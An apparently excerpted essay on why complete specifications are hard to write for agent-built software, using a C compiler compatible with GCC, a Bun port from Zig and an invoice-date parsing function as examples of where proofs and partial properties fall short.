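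The proof had an advantage over the other projects because its whole goal fits into one sentence that mathematicians had agreed on years before. A complete specification of a program would have to give the right behaviour for every input, and nobody has written one for most software.

C comes closer than most, since it has an official standard. But the standard deliberately leaves some behaviour up to each compiler, and Linux also uses extensions that GCC's developers added to the language. Carlini therefore asked for a compiler compatible with GCC, so in practice GCC's behaviour was part of the specification.

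The old Zig code was the closest thing Bun had to a specification, but an exact copy would have preserved 128 bugs that users wanted fixed. Someone had to decide which differences between the versions were mistakes and which were improvements, as with the configuration file that only the new version could read. Many of these decisions come up only when a user notices something odd. Nobody was likely to write a rule against `oxfmtr`, for example, before it appeared on a screen.

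A company might require its invoice-date function to read every date in the form 03/04/2026 with the day first, and an agent could prove that the function it wrote always does so. The proof would be correct, but the function would still misread the first invoice from an American supplier. To specify the function completely, the company would also have to describe how to recognise American invoices, what to do with "3rd April" or a smudged digit, and when to ask a person. That specification might be as long as the function, and if an agent wrote it, someone would have to review it just as carefully.

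Partial specifications are often more practical. The company can require that the function never crash, that it never return 31 February, and that writing out a date and reading it back give the same date. An agent can prove these properties, or a fuzzer can test them, without a list of correct answers. But a function that always swaps the day and month when both are 12 or less could satisfy all three, so the company still needs some old invoices whose dates it knows.
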